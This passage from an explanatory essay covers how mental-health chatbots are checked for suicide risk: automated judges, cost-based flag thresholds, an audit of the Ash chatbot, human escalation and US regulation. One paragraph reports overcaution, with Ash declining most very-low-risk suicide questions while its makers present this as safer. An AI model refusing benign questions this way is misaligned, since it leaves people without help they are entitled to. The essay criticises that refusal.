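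Automated evaluation can also be repeated. Transluce tested dozens of models with the same simulated users and could see how behaviour changed between generations, without exposing a real person to any of the models. Clinicians could not have scored 50,000 conversations for 14 behaviours in a reasonable time. A developer can rerun such a test after every update, even a small one like the GPT-4o release. Part of OpenAI's remedy was to add an automated test for the fault it had missed.

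Human review is also error-prone. Most clinicians in Kalinich and colleagues' study did worse than the strongest models. In RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), language models rated possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts. Gemini did about as well as school staff before training in suicide intervention, and ChatGPT about as well as doctoral students in clinical psychology. Claude did better than people who had just completed suicide intervention training, and better than psychiatrists and other professionals in earlier studies.

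These results support using judges to recognise danger, but they support using them to evaluate whole replies less strongly. Deciding whether a statement is suicidal, or rating a set of prepared answers, is a narrower task than noticing that a fluent 200-word reply omits the warning this user needed. Prompted judges have often done poorly at the broader task.

### Thresholds that depend on the action

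Safety needs its own threshold because a dangerous reply can still have a high average score. A reply that scores 1 for safety and 5 on the other six criteria averages 4.43, which is higher than the average score of first drafts in the TheraAgent test. A system that sends the draft with the best average could choose that reply over a safe one with a lower average. Requiring a minimum safety score prevents this if the safety scores are accurate.

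How low the threshold for a flag should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a reply is unsafe, M the cost of missing an unsafe reply and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting on a flag is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 500 times as bad as an unnecessary revision, the system should revise any reply with more than a 0.2% chance of being unsafe. The flagged replies in the earlier example had a 4% chance on average, so revising them makes sense even though most of the flags were wrong. More drastic actions, such as alerting a relative or an emergency service, can require a higher chance. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a wrong alert, the chance should be above 9%, so a flag from that judge alone would not justify an alert.

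A developer could set one threshold for revising a reply, a higher one for showing a crisis number, and the highest for involving another person. Too many crisis messages can also do harm. A user who mentions an old suicide attempt while talking about something else may feel dismissed if the chatbot switches to a script.

### Expert audits

Clinicians can audit only some of the conversations. If they read only flagged ones, they will find the judge's false alarms but none of its misses. A purely random sample of unflagged conversations is unbiased but inefficient. In the example, the 100 missed replies are spread among 979,120 that passed, so clinicians would have to read nearly 10,000 replies on average to find one.

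In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, using a second judge to narrow the search. Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The chatbot was trained on expert annotations to recognise risk and give crisis resources. Ash also has a separate classifier for user messages, in which a fast model flags anything suspicious and a slower language model checks the flags. When the classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

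For the audit, another language model scored every conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations that this model flagged but the classifier did not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive runs needed for the judge to flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 |
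| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Of these, user received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

In September, 231 of the 276 conversations contained no risk, an example of the base-rate problem. The results also show the value of having two layers, because the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations with a confirmed risk that the classifier missed. Even if all 456 of the classifier's shared flags were right, it missed 15% of the risky conversations in the judge's set. In one conversation that the classifier could not catch, a user had set up a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and later used only the code. The chatbot recognised it and provided crisis resources.

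The three failures involved self-harm rather than suicide, and one consisted of the letters "SH" in a final message. Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of zero in 20,000 for suicide risk, but the psychologists did not read the 19,200 conversations that the judge had not flagged. They describe their overall estimate as a lower bound. The absence of failures in December may also be partly due to the stricter flagging rule, since an ambiguous message like "SH" might not be marked positive in three runs out of four. Reading 3,000 random unflagged conversations would put a limit on how many failures the judge missed. If none contained a failure, the rate among unflagged conversations would be below about 0.1%, or at most 19 conversations.

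The same paper shows why an audit should also look for excessive caution. On 30 questions about suicide from an earlier study, Ash gave far fewer direct answers than three GPT-5 models, and the paper presents this as safer behaviour. But Ash answered only 5% of the questions clinicians had rated very low in risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. One of the medium-risk questions came from a person having suicidal thoughts who wanted advice. A measure that counts a direct answer to this person as a failure could teach a chatbot to avoid answering the people who most need a reply.

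### Escalation to people

A feedback loop should hand the conversation to a person when no draft passes the safety threshold, or when the danger comes from the user's situation and no wording can resolve it. In practice, most chatbots can offer only a phone number or a link. Transluce found that the consumer apps it tested were not generally safer than the same models without an app, apart from their banners with crisis resources.

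OpenAI has added a ChatGPT feature that lets a user name a trusted person whom the chatbot can contact if the user is at risk of suicide. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that a person in crisis may have difficulty setting it up. A developer could ask new users to choose a contact before a crisis, but some will have nobody they want to name, and a false alarm could reveal a user's private thoughts to a relative.

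Clinics have a better option because they can send flagged conversations to a nurse on duty, provided they set the flagging threshold so that one nurse can keep up. At 23 flags for each unsafe reply, staff may start dismissing flags without reading them properly. The clinic should also record what happened after each handover, including whether the user spoke to anyone, since otherwise it will know only how often the system sent an alert.

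### What regulators ask for

In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put generative AI for mental health before its Digital Health Advisory Committee. According to Moen, the committee's topics included detecting suicidality. The committee advises the FDA but can't set rules. The FDA's authority also depends on a product's intended use, so a chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression can fall under the agency's medical device rules, while a general-purpose chatbot that gives similar replies may not.

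New York's law on AI companions and California's Senate Bill 243, both from 2025, require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to crisis services. California also requires operators to publish their protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

Neither law sets a minimum share of at-risk users that a protocol must detect. California's referral count is a weak substitute, because an operator can raise it either by detecting more people in danger or by showing a hotline number to more people who are not. In the example with a million replies, a judge that triggered a referral with every flag would produce 20,880 referrals, and a regulator could not tell from that total that it had missed 100 replies. The regulator would learn much more from an audit of unflagged conversations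 and a record of how many users reached the crisis service.
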